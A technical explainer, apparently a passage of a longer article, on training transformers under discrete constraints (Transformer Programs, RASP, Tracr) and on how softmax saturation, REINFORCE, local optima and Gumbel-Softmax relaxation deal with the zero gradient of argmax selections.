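# Training transformers to execute discrete programs: how Gumbel-Softmax, sparsemax and top-k selection handle the missing gradient

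## What a transformer needs in order to run a discrete program

Training a transformer to execute a discrete program means fitting a neural network to examples so that someone can afterwards rewrite it as ordinary code. A discrete program is a list of steps that each do one definite thing, such as reading a variable, copying from a position or returning a value. An ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, instead mixes a little information from every position with a little from every internal feature. Training can improve it by shifting the proportions of the mixture by small amounts, but a discrete program has no such proportions to adjust. Gumbel-Softmax, sparsemax and top-k selection let a network use mixtures during training and finish with definite choices.

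### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes as input a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens are words or pieces of words in a language model, and mostly single letters and digits in the toy problems common in this literature. Each token enters the network as a vector, called its embedding, which also carries the token's position. The vectors pass in parallel through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

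Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j, which gives one score per pair, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}$$

Position i then receives the weighted average of all the values. For example, scores of 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5 become weights of about 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10. The feed-forward part, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms the output of attention at each position separately.

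Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total at each position, the residual stream, and later layers read from that total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The paper also points out that the stream has no preferred axes. If one rotated the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, the network would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect coordinate 17 of an ordinary residual stream to mean anything in particular.

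After the last layer, a linear classifier turns the vector at each position into one score per possible answer. These scores are logits, the general name for learned real-valued scores used to select among options. A hard selection takes the option with the highest logit (the argmax) and ignores the rest. It produces a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the chosen option and zeros elsewhere.

Training starts from random weights. The network produces an answer, and a loss function measures how wrong it is. Backpropagation then computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight by applying the chain rule backwards from the output through each operation. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This works only if a small change in a weight makes some small change in the loss.

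### A programming language shaped like a transformer

To say that a transformer runs a program, we need a language whose operations match what the network can do. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced one, called the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP). A RASP program manipulates only sequences of the same length as the input and square matrices of the same size. Elementwise operations, such as adding 1 to every entry, correspond to the MLPs, and a pair of operations called select and aggregate corresponds to an attention head.

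Select takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a yes-or-no test, and returns a matrix that marks which keys pass the test for which query. With keys [0, 1, 2], queries [1, 2, 3] and the test "key is less than query", the first row marks only the first key, the second row the first two, and the third row all three. Aggregate takes such a matrix and a sequence of values, and averages the marked values in each row. Applied to the values [10, 20, 30], the matrix just described gives [10, 15, 20]. Reversing a string takes two lines:

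```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On the input "hey", position 0 has the query 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, so it receives the "y" at position 2. RASP computes the length n by averaging an indicator that is 1 only at the first position, which gives 1/n, and then inverting the result. The average needs its own attention head in an earlier layer, so reversal takes two layers. A third operation, selector_width, counts the marked keys in each row. If each position selects every position that holds the same token as it does, "hello" gives [1, 1, 2, 2, 1].

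The language leaves out features that transformers lack. For example, it has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

### Compiling a program and learning one

One of two ways to get a transformer that runs a RASP-like program is to write the program and compile it. Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads a program needs but did not produce concrete weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that does. Tracr first traces the program into a graph with one node per operation. It then works out which values each variable can take, a finite set because the vocabulary and input length are finite. Next, it translates each node separately, turning elementwise operations into MLPs and select-aggregate pairs into attention heads, and assigns these blocks to layers so that each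 comes after everything it depends on. Every variable gets its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others. Finally, Tracr writes out the weight matrices. A compiled program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens seen so far has a 14-dimensional residual stream, with 12 dimensions for the input embeddings and two for the quantities the program computes.

Compilation involves no gradients, so the mismatch between programs and training never comes up. The price is that somebody must already know the program.

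The other way is to learn the program from examples, but there is little assurance that ordinary training will produce a program one could write down. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers to sort, single-layer networks did as well as the two-layer ones their RASP program called for. The attention patterns were nearly uniform, and the networks had apparently learned to count how often each token occurs and work out the sorted order from the counts. Lindner and colleagues froze the weights of a compiled sorting model and trained a single projection matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, yet the outputs of its layers had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. Training that one matrix appeared to change how the model stored each token's target position, from a one-hot vector to a single number.

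Ordinary transformers also tend to pack many features into overlapping directions of the residual stream, which is called superposition. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) identifies this entanglement as the main obstacle to recovering symbolic expressions from them. Even so, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) often recovers a simple program from small models that generalise to longer inputs. It rewrites the trained transformer as a large RASP program and then searches for a small part that suffices.

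The alternative is to constrain the network before training so that whatever it learns is a program. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) calls finding a suitable constraint the difficult part, and mentions no known solution for C-RASP, a variant of RASP built around counting. A workable set of constraints exists for a language close to the original RASP.

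### The Transformer Program

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restrict what a transformer's residual stream may contain and what each component may do with it. They call a transformer that obeys these constraints a Transformer Program.

The residual stream is divided into named slots. Each slot holds one categorical variable with k possible values (its cardinality), stored as a one-hot vector of length k. The stream starts with two variables, the token and its position. With m variables, the stream holds mk numbers at each sequence position, of which m are 1 and the rest are 0.

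A head reads from these slots through three gates, one each for its key, its query and its value. A gate is a one-hot vector π of length m, and it fixes the matrix that reads from the stream:

$$W = [\pi_1 I_k; \dots; \pi_m I_k]^\top$$

Here I_k is the k × k identity matrix. Multiplying the residual stream by W copies the slot where π has its 1 and drops the others, so the head reads one variable for each purpose. The head's output goes into a new slot at the end of the row, where nothing can overwrite it. A model with L layers of H categorical heads each therefore ends with (2 + LH)k numbers per position.

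Which positions attend to which depends on a predicate matrix, k × k, filled with zeros and ones and with exactly one 1 in each row. The row stands for a value of the query variable, and the 1 marks the key value that this query value matches. The scores are

$$S = xW_Q\,W_{\text{predicate}}\,(xW_K)^\top$$

and since everything in the product is one-hot, S_ij equals 1 when the key at position j has the value that the query at position i calls for, and 0 otherwise. Several query values may share a key value, but no query value can have two. That is narrower than RASP, where "less than" is a perfectly good test. Friedman and colleagues tried allowing several 1s per row in preliminary experiments. Accuracy was similar and the programs were harder to understand, so they kept the narrow version.

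RASP can average numbers but not categorical values such as letters, so a categorical head then selects a single key, the argmax of its row of scores. If no key matches, the head attends to the first token of the sequence, a special start marker. If several match, it attends to the closest, because the scores are multiplied by a bias that falls from 1 for a neighbouring position to 1/N at distance N, where N is the length of the sequence. A position's bias toward itself is also 1/N, which discourages it from attending to itself.

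Counting requires a different kind of head, a numerical head, which uses the same sort of predicate but can attend to any number of keys, including none, and sums their values. The input includes an extra variable that equals 1 at every position, so a head that sums this variable over the matching keys counts them, much as selector_width does. These counts are whole numbers between 0 and N. A second-layer head that sums them can output values up to N², so the range is still finite.

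That bound lets the feed-forward layers act as lookup tables. Each layer reads two variables through gates of the same kind and returns one new categorical variable. It is still a small neural network, but its output passes through an argmax, and its possible inputs are few enough to list. For categorical variables there are k² pairs, or 64 when k is 8. In a program that checks whether brackets balance, one learned table takes the current bracket and the one before it, and returns 13, an arbitrary label, whenever an opening bracket is followed immediately by a closing bracket of the wrong type. A head in the next layer attends to positions marked 13 and passes the error signal on to later positions.

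The final classifier stays continuous. It uses real-valued weights to add up a contribution from every variable for each possible answer, then picks the answer with the largest total. In their conference slides, Friedman and colleagues split the model into a discrete feature extractor and a continuous feature classifier. An extracted program therefore ends in a table of decimal numbers that determines part of its behaviour.

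### What the code is good for

After training, any choices that are still soft are made discrete, and a fixed procedure converts the network into Python. Each attention head becomes a function full of if-statements, and each MLP becomes a lookup table. Programmers can then set breakpoints to inspect how the code runs, which helps address the common complaint that nobody can audit neural networks, predict where they will fail or find the cause of a failure.

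Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) give an example of the benefit in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*. They trained a program to label each value in a sequence with the number of times it occurs, and it labeled every sequence in its test sample correctly. They then translated the program and the task's specification into logical constraints and had an automatic solver search for a violation. The solver found that, given seven copies of the digit 4, the program output six at every position. The cause was visible in the code. The relevant head matched 4 with 4 and correctly counted seven, but the classifier had answer columns only for one to six, since no training example had needed a seven.

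Retraining the whole model from five random starting points, with added examples that had larger counts, produced five networks that gave the right answer on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. The missing column does not explain all the errors, though, because a related model failed on 42 inputs, including some where the correct answer was six, which was available to it.

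An exhaustive check like this is possible because the task is tiny. Even readable programs can be too long to understand fully. Lee and colleagues also studied programs that rank values by frequency, each with more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components (attention heads and lookup tables together). They could trace why a particular answer was wrong, but they did not recover the full ranking algorithm.

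### A worked example

The smallest interesting Transformer Program completes a pattern. Its input alternates letters and digits and ends with a letter, and the answer is the digit that followed that letter earlier. For a1b2b2a, the answer is 1. If the letter is new, the answer is "unknown".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism that ordinary transformers use for this kind of task. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It has to recognise the token to copy by its predecessor, but a token's representation initially contains no information about the preceding token. A head in an earlier layer adds that information.

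Friedman and colleagues trained a model with two layers, one categorical head in each and no feed-forward layers. All variables have cardinality 10: there are ten positions, and ten tokens (four letters, four digits, a start marker and a padding marker). Each position may attend only to earlier ones. In the solution it learned, the first head copies the previous token into a new slot:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
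|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| First head's output | – | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The second head uses the token as its query and the first head's output as its key. At position 7 the query is "a". The only earlier position with "a" in the bottom row is position 2, so the head copies its token, 1. At position 3 the query is "b" and nothing earlier matches, so the head defaults to the start marker, which the classifier can map to "unknown".

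For this to work, training has to settle the following:

- the first head's three gates, with two variables to choose from: position for the query, position for the key, token for the value;
- the ten rows of the first head's predicate matrix, with ten options each, which should point one position back;
- the second head's three gates, now with three variables to choose from: token for the query, the first head's output for the key, token for the value;
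- the ten rows of the second head's predicate matrix, again with ten options each, which should match every letter with itself.

That makes 26 stored choices. Each head also selects exactly one position to attend to, for every position of every input.

Some of the rows can change with little or no effect on the program's answers. The second head's rows for digits and markers hardly matter, because the task requires answers only at letters. In the learned program, all six of these rows point at the padding marker. The first head's row for position 9 points at position 0 instead of position 8, which is harmless because no later position could use the result. The program made no errors on held-out test data. The gates leave much less room for error. If the second head takes its key from the tokens instead of the first head's output, it matches an "a" with an earlier "a" and copies back the letter,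 no matter how well the first head works.

The number of possible settings is easy to work out. A head that chooses among m variables of cardinality k has m options for each of its three gates and k options for each of the k rows of its predicate matrix, so it has

$$m^3 \, k^k$$

settings in all. For the first head that is 8 × 10¹⁰, for the second 27 × 10¹⁰, and for the pair about 2 × 10²². Cardinality drives the growth. A first-layer head with two variables has about 134 million settings when k is 8, and about 1.5 × 10²⁰ when k is 16. A lookup table with two categorical inputs is far worse, since each of its k² entries can take k values: for k = 8 that allows up to 8⁶⁴ tables, a number with 58 digits.

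The two heads above have 2 × 10²² possible settings, too many to try one by one. Friedman and colleagues give every option a logit, 215 in total for these heads, and train the logits by gradient descent. They replace each hard selection with Gumbel-Softmax, a continuous approximation (a relaxation). Suppose that partway through training, the second head's key gate has logits of 1.2 for the first head's output, 0.8 for the token and −0.5 for the position. A hard selection gives (1, 0, 0), so the second head reads only the first head's output, which is the right variable. A plain softmax gives (0.54, 0.36, 0.10), so the head reads a blend of all three variables, which no line of the final program can express.

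## Finding where the gradient stops

A Transformer Program makes every choice with an argmax, and backpropagation cannot get through an argmax. In the pattern-completion program, this affects all 26 stored choices and each head's selection of a position. If every choice is hard, gradient descent can train only the weights of the continuous final classifier.

Two other problems have symptoms similar to those of a missing gradient. Replacing the argmax with a softmax always gives a gradient, but it can be too small to use. Even when the gradient is large enough, training can lead to a bad local optimum, a setting that no small change improves even though a much better program exists. Longer training might help a model with small gradients but will not help one at a local optimum.

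A single selection shows most of this. Suppose a component must read one of three variables, which hold the values 3, 7 and 1. Its logits for them are 1.2, 0.9 and −0.5. The right answer is 7, and the loss is the squared difference between the output and 7. (Variables in a Transformer Program are usually one-hot vectors, but single numbers keep the arithmetic short.)

### A flat loss with a cliff in it

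Argmax picks the first option, so the output is 3 and the loss is 16. Raising the second logit from 0.9 to 0.91, or even to 1.19, changes neither. The derivative of the loss with respect to every logit is exactly zero, so gradient descent doesn't change the logits. At 1.2 the first two options tie and the derivative is undefined. Just above 1.2 the loss drops to 0, but the gradient at 0.9 gives no indication that raising the second logit by slightly more than 0.3 would eliminate the loss.

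The same holds for any number of options. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains that argmax is piecewise constant, with a Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input) that is zero almost everywhere and undefined at ties. Ties take up no volume in the space of logits, so a random starting point practically never lands on one. Much larger systems have the same problem. *Lngram* (2026) describes a language-model component that turns thresholded numbers into bits and the bits into table addresses, and its lookup also has zero gradient almost everywhere. To train the component, *Lngram* uses the difference between the table's outputs with a given bit forced to 0 and forced to 1 as a substitute gradient.

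A hard selection lets some gradient through. The derivative of the loss with respect to the selected value is 2(3 − 7) = −8, and it flows back to whatever produced the 3. If that value were trainable, gradient descent would raise it to 7, which changes the contents of the wrong variable without correcting the selection. The variable that already holds 7 gets no gradient because it wasn't selected.

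### Softmax and saturation

The usual substitute for argmax is a softmax whose logits are first divided by a temperature τ. The derivative of a weight pᵢ is easiest to find from its logarithm, log pᵢ = zᵢ/τ − log Σₗ exp(zₗ/τ). Differentiating with respect to zⱼ gives (δᵢⱼ − pⱼ)/τ, where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by pᵢ turns this into the derivative of pᵢ itself:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,p_i(\delta_{ij} - p_j), \qquad J = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)$$

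*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) gives the matrix version. If p is a one-hot vector, every entry of J is zero.

In the example, the output is now the weighted average y = Σ pᵢvᵢ, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = 2(y - 7)\,\frac{p_j\,(v_j - y)}{\tau}$$

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives the same pattern for ordinary attention scores, in which a score rises if its value would reduce the error more than the current average does. At τ = 1 the weights are about 0.52, 0.39 and 0.10, the output is 4.35, and the gradient on the three logits is (3.7, −5.4, 1.7). Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so it correctly raises the second logit and lowers the other two.

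Changing only the temperature has a large effect:

| Temperature | Weight on the 7 | Output | Loss | Gradient on the second logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 4.00 | 8.97 | −2.2 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 4.35 | 7.02 | −5.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 3.73 | 10.70 | −19.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3.19 | 14.52 | −13.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 3.01 | 15.92 | −1.6 |
| 0.01 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.00 | 16.00 | −3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Lowering τ at first makes the gradient larger because of the factor 1/τ, but somewhere below τ = 0.2 the weight on the 7 shrinks fast enough to make the gradient smaller. This saturation is exponential. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) proves that the softmax derivatives between the leading options and the rest shrink like e^(−Δ), where Δ is the gap between their scaled logits. At τ = 0.01, Δ is 0.3/0.01 = 30. The derivative of the second weight with respect to its own unscaled logit is then about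 9 × 10⁻¹², and the gradient of the loss is 32 times larger in magnitude because the error and the difference between the values multiply that derivative.

With a learning rate of 0.05, plain gradient descent would change the second logit by about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.9 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so rounding would erase the step. Adam, the optimiser that Friedman and colleagues use, can magnify a tiny gradient because it divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. However, that measure falls slowly after the larger gradients from earlier in training.

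A low temperature can also make some gradients very large. If the second logit were 1.2, tied with the first, its gradient at τ = 0.01 would be −400. A very cold softmax therefore behaves much like argmax, with a loss that is flat almost everywhere and extremely steep near ties. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) measured this steepness in GPT-2. Below τ = 0.1, the largest sensitivity of attention weights to their scores, across all 144 heads, grew in proportion to 1/τ.

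Training can also saturate a softmax at a fixed temperature, since multiplying all the logits by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten. In *LUCID*, Duvvuri, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to copy its input and then, without resetting the weights, switched the task to computing running averages. While the model learned to copy, the off-diagonal entries of its softmax Jacobian fell about a thousandfold, and its loss on the second task then stayed high. A model with their modified attention, which sharpens its focus by other means, adapted within a few thousand steps. The two models differ in more than their Jacobians, so the comparison suggests, but does not establish, that saturation kept the first model from adapting.

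Attention can sharpen without saturating the softmax. Emadi followed three 774-million-parameter models through early training, and the average largest weight in a row of attention rose from 0.010 to 0.174. For at least half of the sampled rows in each layer, the softmax stayed close to its maximum sensitivity. Its derivatives nearly vanish only when one option has almost all the weight, which is the state a discrete program has to reach.

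The overall size of a model's gradient is a poor guide to whether its selections are being trained. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) gives an extreme example from clustering, where a softmax assigns points to cluster centres. At the lowest temperature tested, the softmax Jacobian fell to 10⁻²⁸, yet the gradients with respect to the data points stayed close to those of the hard problem, because the distances depend on the points directly. In a Transformer Program, the classifier can likewise have large gradients while the selections have none. Recording the gradient on each selection's logits separately is safer.

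### Mixing outputs and averaging losses

At τ = 1 the softmax has a loss of 7.0, but no option has that loss. The three hard choices have losses of 16, 0 and 36. If the component picked one at random with the softmax weights as probabilities, its expected loss would be

$$0.520 \times 16 + 0.385 \times 0 + 0.095 \times 36 \approx 11.7$$

For squared error, the average loss from sampling one option according to the weights exceeds the loss of the weighted mixture by the variance of the values under those weights, here 4.7. This gap is zero at the corners of the probability simplex (the set of non-negative weight vectors that sum to 1), where one option has all the weight. Everywhere else, it is positive unless all the options with nonzero weight have the same value.

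The two losses also have different gradients, (2.2, −4.5, 2.3) for the expected loss and (3.7, −5.4, 1.7) for the mixture. The expected loss pushes down the third option the most, which is the worst choice on its own, while the mixture pushes down the first the most.

If the right answer were 3 instead of 7, training could stop at weights that give the wrong answer under argmax. Weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 give an output of 0.3 + 2.1 + 0.6 = 3, so the mixture's loss and gradient are both zero. But argmax selects the third variable and outputs 1, for a loss of 4, even though the first variable holds the right answer. *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* (2023) describes something similar in trained networks. Soft attention can bring the loss close to zero without ever concentrating its weight on one part of the input, and in many examples it left only middling weight on the correct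 part.

In *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018) give a general account of how soft attention differs from averaging over discrete choices. If z is the one-hot choice and f is everything the network does afterwards, soft attention computes f(E[z]), while averaging over choices computes E[f(z)]. The more curved f is, the more these can differ. The researchers found that soft attention works very well in practice and often sharpens on its own during training, but models trained on the exact average outperformed it on machine translation and visual question answering.

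The exact average requires one evaluation of the network per option. That is feasible for a single selection, but the two-head program from the previous section has about 2 × 10²² settings. Relaxations avoid these evaluations by smoothing each selection separately and passing the blend on. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* distinguishes this local smoothing from global smoothing, which averages the output of the whole program. The resulting functions differ when smoothing is heavy and are nearly the same when it is light. Gumbel-Softmax moves somewhat closer to averaging by adding random noise to the logits.

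### The score-function estimator

It is also possible to estimate the gradient of the expected loss by sampling hard choices, with no relaxation at all. If option i has probability pᵢ and loss ℓᵢ, then

$$\nabla \sum_i p_i \ell_i = \sum_i \ell_i \nabla p_i = \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i\,\nabla \log p_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_i\,\nabla \log p_i\right]$$

The middle step uses the identity ∇pᵢ = pᵢ ∇log pᵢ. The final expression is an average over sampled options, so drawing one option, running the program and multiplying its loss by ∇log pᵢ gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. This is the score-function estimator, better known in machine learning as REINFORCE. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) notes that the loss need not be differentiable or even continuous in the sampled choice, so everything after the selection can stay discrete.

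For a softmax at τ = 1, the derivative of log pᵢ with respect to zⱼ is δᵢⱼ − pⱼ. The example has only three possible samples:

| Value read | Probability | Loss | Estimated gradient on the three logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.520 | 16 | (7.7, −6.2, −1.5) |
| 7 | 0.385 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | 0.095 | 36 | (−18.7, −13.9, 32.6) |
| Average | | 11.7 | (2.2, −4.5, 2.3) |

The single-sample estimates average to the gradient of the expected loss, but none of them resembles it. The model learns nothing from a sample that reads the correct value, 7. A sample that reads the 1 raises the logit of 3, a wrong value, more than the logit of 7. The estimates for the third logit have a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 9.8.

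Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the loss can reduce the variance of the estimate. The average stays the same because the expected value of ∇log pᵢ is zero, as *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) shows. With the expected loss of 11.7 as the baseline, reading the 7 gives an estimate of (6.1, −7.2, 1.1), so a gradient descent step now makes the correct choice more likely. The standard deviation on the second logit falls from 4.2 to 3.1.

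More options make the estimates noisier. Suppose there are K equally likely options, one with a loss of 0 and the rest with a loss of 1. The true gradient has a length of about 1/K, since a small shift in probability barely changes the expected loss, but an estimate from any wrong option still has a length of about 1. The noise relative to the signal therefore grows in proportion to K. According to *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), the estimator's variance grows linearly with the number of dimensions of the sampled vector, which makes it especially hard to use for categorical choices.

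Adding more selections increases the noise further. Suppose a program made 26 independent selections like the one in the example and added up their losses. The estimator multiplies each selection's ∇log pᵢ by the total loss, which includes random variation from the other 25. Even with the expected total as the baseline, the standard deviation of the estimate for the second logit rises from 3.1 to about 27, while the true gradient is still −4.5. Just reducing the noise to the size of the true gradient would take about 35 samples per step.

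Experiments mostly support this. *Rao-Blackwellized Stochastic Gradients for Discrete Distributions* (2018) reports that REINFORCE often has too much variance to be useful, and proposes summing exactly over the few most likely options and sampling only from the rest. Deng and colleagues found that the advantage of exact averaging disappeared when they trained with hard attention, which draws one sample and uses REINFORCE. Hard attention also optimises only a lower bound on the original objective, so noise may not be the whole explanation.

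Silva and White (2024), in *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?*, compared sampling methods with continuation methods, which start from a smooth problem and gradually turn it into the discrete one. Sampling did well on small problems, but continuation clearly outperformed it on large ones, such as deciding which weights of a network to remove, even where the sampling methods drew 100 samples. This is probably the best general argument for relaxing the choices even though doing so changes the objective. He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, describe a continuing trade-off between unbiased estimators that are noisy or need extra evaluations and biased ones that need little computation.

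### Selections in series

The chain rule multiplies derivatives along a path, so one hard argmax blocks every path that passes through it, however soft the rest of the network is. Soft selections can block a path gradually by shrinking the gradient at each step. In the example, the derivative of the second weight with respect to its own logit is 0.24 at τ = 1, and three such factors multiply to 0.013. At τ = 0.05, the single factor is 0.049 and three multiply to about 0.0001. At τ = 0.01, two factors are enough to reach 10⁻²². A real network adds up many paths that also contain other factors, but saturation still shrinks the gradient. *Echo* (2026), for instance, shows that highly concentrated attention suppresses the gradient to the query, and therefore to every earlier component that helped compute the query.

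Ordinary transformers have a way around this. Emadi notes that when each component's input is normalised, as is common, the gradient includes a term that passes straight down the residual stream. Transformer Programs also have a shortcut, because the classifier reads every variable directly. But in the pattern-completion program, the gradient through this shortcut reflects only whether the token copied by the first head helps the classifier by itself, not whether it makes a good key for the second head.

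The useful signal reaches the first head only through the second head's attention and key gate. If the gate gives the first head's output a weight of 0.54, it scales that signal by 0.54. If a hard gate has selected the token variable instead, the signal is zero. Reading the first head's output also does little to lower the loss until the first head copies the right thing. Because each choice helps only once the other is in place, training can easily get stuck in a local optimum even when every gradient is large enough to use.

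### Local optima

*TerpreT* (2016), which introduced a language for comparing ways of learning programs, includes a task simple enough to analyse completely. K binary variables sit in a ring, the first is fixed at 0, and every neighbouring pair must be equal, so the solution is all zeros. The relaxed version gives each variable a probability of being 1. If a stretch of variables has settled on 1 while those around it have settled on 0, a variable on the boundary has one neighbour at 0 and one at 1. The gradients from the two neighbours cancel, so the variable stays at 0.5. There are at least 2^((K−1)/2) such arrangements.

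Gradient descent gets caught in them. From random starting points, it found the answer in every run for K = 4, in 53% of runs for K = 8, in 14% for K = 16 and in none for K = 32. Standard tricks such as adding noise to the gradient helped a lot, and the best of 100 random hyperparameter settings succeeded in 70% of runs at K = 32, but nothing worked at K = 128.

The same paper found that training for longer helped little. On two small circuit-design tasks, none of 2,400 runs succeeded. Repeating the search with five times as many passes over the data produced one success on one task and three on the other. More recent systems still make several attempts in case some fail. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) starts its search for each program from several points at once, and Friedman and colleagues train five models from different random starts and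 keep the best.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for where training goes wrong. They used string reversal, with 16 possible tokens and a maximum length of 16, for which they could write a correct two-layer program. Three training runs from random weights produced programs that got only 23% to 24% of tokens right. The researchers then set the attention layers' gates and predicate matrices, and the choice of variables that the lookup table reads, to the correct solution by hand and trained the rest. Two runs reached 99.9% and the third 80.8%.

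Next, they left one component at a time random:

| Component left random | Accuracy in three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| First attention layer's gates | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| First attention layer's predicate matrix | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| Lookup table's choice of inputs | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| Second attention layer's gates | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
| Second attention layer's predicate matrix | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |

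The model could learn what the lookup table should read, but it could not recover the gates of either attention layer, even when every other choice was already correct. Friedman and colleagues suggest that attention layers may be more prone to local minima. Three runs per row are too few to rule out that some selections saturated before reaching the right option.

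## Gumbel-Softmax for choosing one option

Friedman and colleagues trained those string-reversal models with Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the logits and then applies a softmax. A plain softmax blends the options in the same proportions until the logits change. With noise, the proportions change at every training step and favour different options, so the loss partly reflects what each option does by itself.

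### The Gumbel-max trick

The Gumbel-max trick uses the same noise to pick an option at random without computing a softmax. For each option, it draws a number Uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, computes Gᵢ = −log(−log Uᵢ), which follows the Gumbel distribution, and adds Gᵢ to the logit zᵢ. It then takes the option with the highest total. This picks each option with exactly its softmax probability.

To see why, define Tᵢ = exp(−(zᵢ + Gᵢ)), which is smallest for the option with the highest noisy logit. Substituting the formula for Gᵢ gives Tᵢ = exp(−zᵢ) · (−log Uᵢ). Since −log Uᵢ is an exponential random variable with rate 1, Tᵢ is an exponential waiting time with rate λᵢ = exp(zᵢ), and it exceeds t with probability exp(−λᵢt). The options are in effect running a race. Option i wins if it arrives at some time t and all the others arrive later:

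$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \int_0^\infty \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-\lambda_j t}\, dt = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_l \lambda_l} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}$$

The Gumbel-max trick moves all the randomness into noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the logits. Once the noise is drawn, the trick adds it to the logits and takes the argmax, which is the only step that blocks the gradient.

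### Replacing the argmax

Gumbel-Softmax swaps that argmax for a softmax at temperature τ:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp((z_i + G_i)/\tau)}{\sum_l \exp((z_l + G_l)/\tau)}$$

As τ approaches 0, y approaches the one-hot vector that the Gumbel-max trick would produce. Two groups published this relaxation independently in 2016. Jang, Gu and Poole gave it its usual name in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. Maddison, Mnih and Teh coined "Concrete", from "continuous" and "discrete", in *The Concrete Distribution*. A later variant, Gumbel-Sparsemax, replaces the softmax with sparsemax.

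In the running example, where the right answer is 7, suppose the three uniform numbers come out as 0.30, 0.60 and 0.50:

| Value | Logit | Noise | Noisy logit | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.19 | 1.01 | 0.33 | 0.004 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 0.57 | 0.996 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.37 | −0.13 | 0.10 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

The noise has raised the score of the 7 above that of the 3. At τ = 1, the component outputs a blend, 5.07, and the loss is 3.7. At τ = 0.1, it outputs 6.98, and the loss is about 0.0002.

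The 7 has the largest weight at both temperatures because dividing by τ doesn't change the order. Rounding a Gumbel-Softmax sample to its largest entry therefore gives an exact softmax sample at any temperature. Before rounding, τ and the number of options n determine how close the samples are to one-hot vectors. *The Concrete Distribution* proves that their density is log-convex when τ is at most 1/(n − 1). A log-convex density has no peak inside the probability simplex, so the samples concentrate towards its edges and corners. The threshold is 0.5 for three options and about 0.11 for the ten options in a predicate row of the pattern-completion program.

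The noise also discourages the false solution that a plain softmax allows, in which weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 blend the options into the right answer, 3. With Gumbel noise, the blend changes from draw to draw and usually misses 3. As τ falls, the average loss approaches that of hard draws with the same probabilities, which is 0.3 × 16 + 0.6 × 4 = 7.2. Gradient descent can then reduce the loss by moving weight to the correct option.

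### Bias at high temperature, noise at low temperature

Backpropagation through a Gumbel-Softmax sample gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss over noisy blends, which differs slightly from the expected loss over hard choices. The higher the temperature, the more these blends differ from hard choices. At τ = 10 the weights are nearly equal whatever the logits are, and the gradient without noise is about (0.18, −0.71, 0.54). A gradient descent step using it lowers the third logit three times as much as the first, whereas a step using the gradient of the true expected loss, (2.2, −4.5, 2.3), lowers both about equally.

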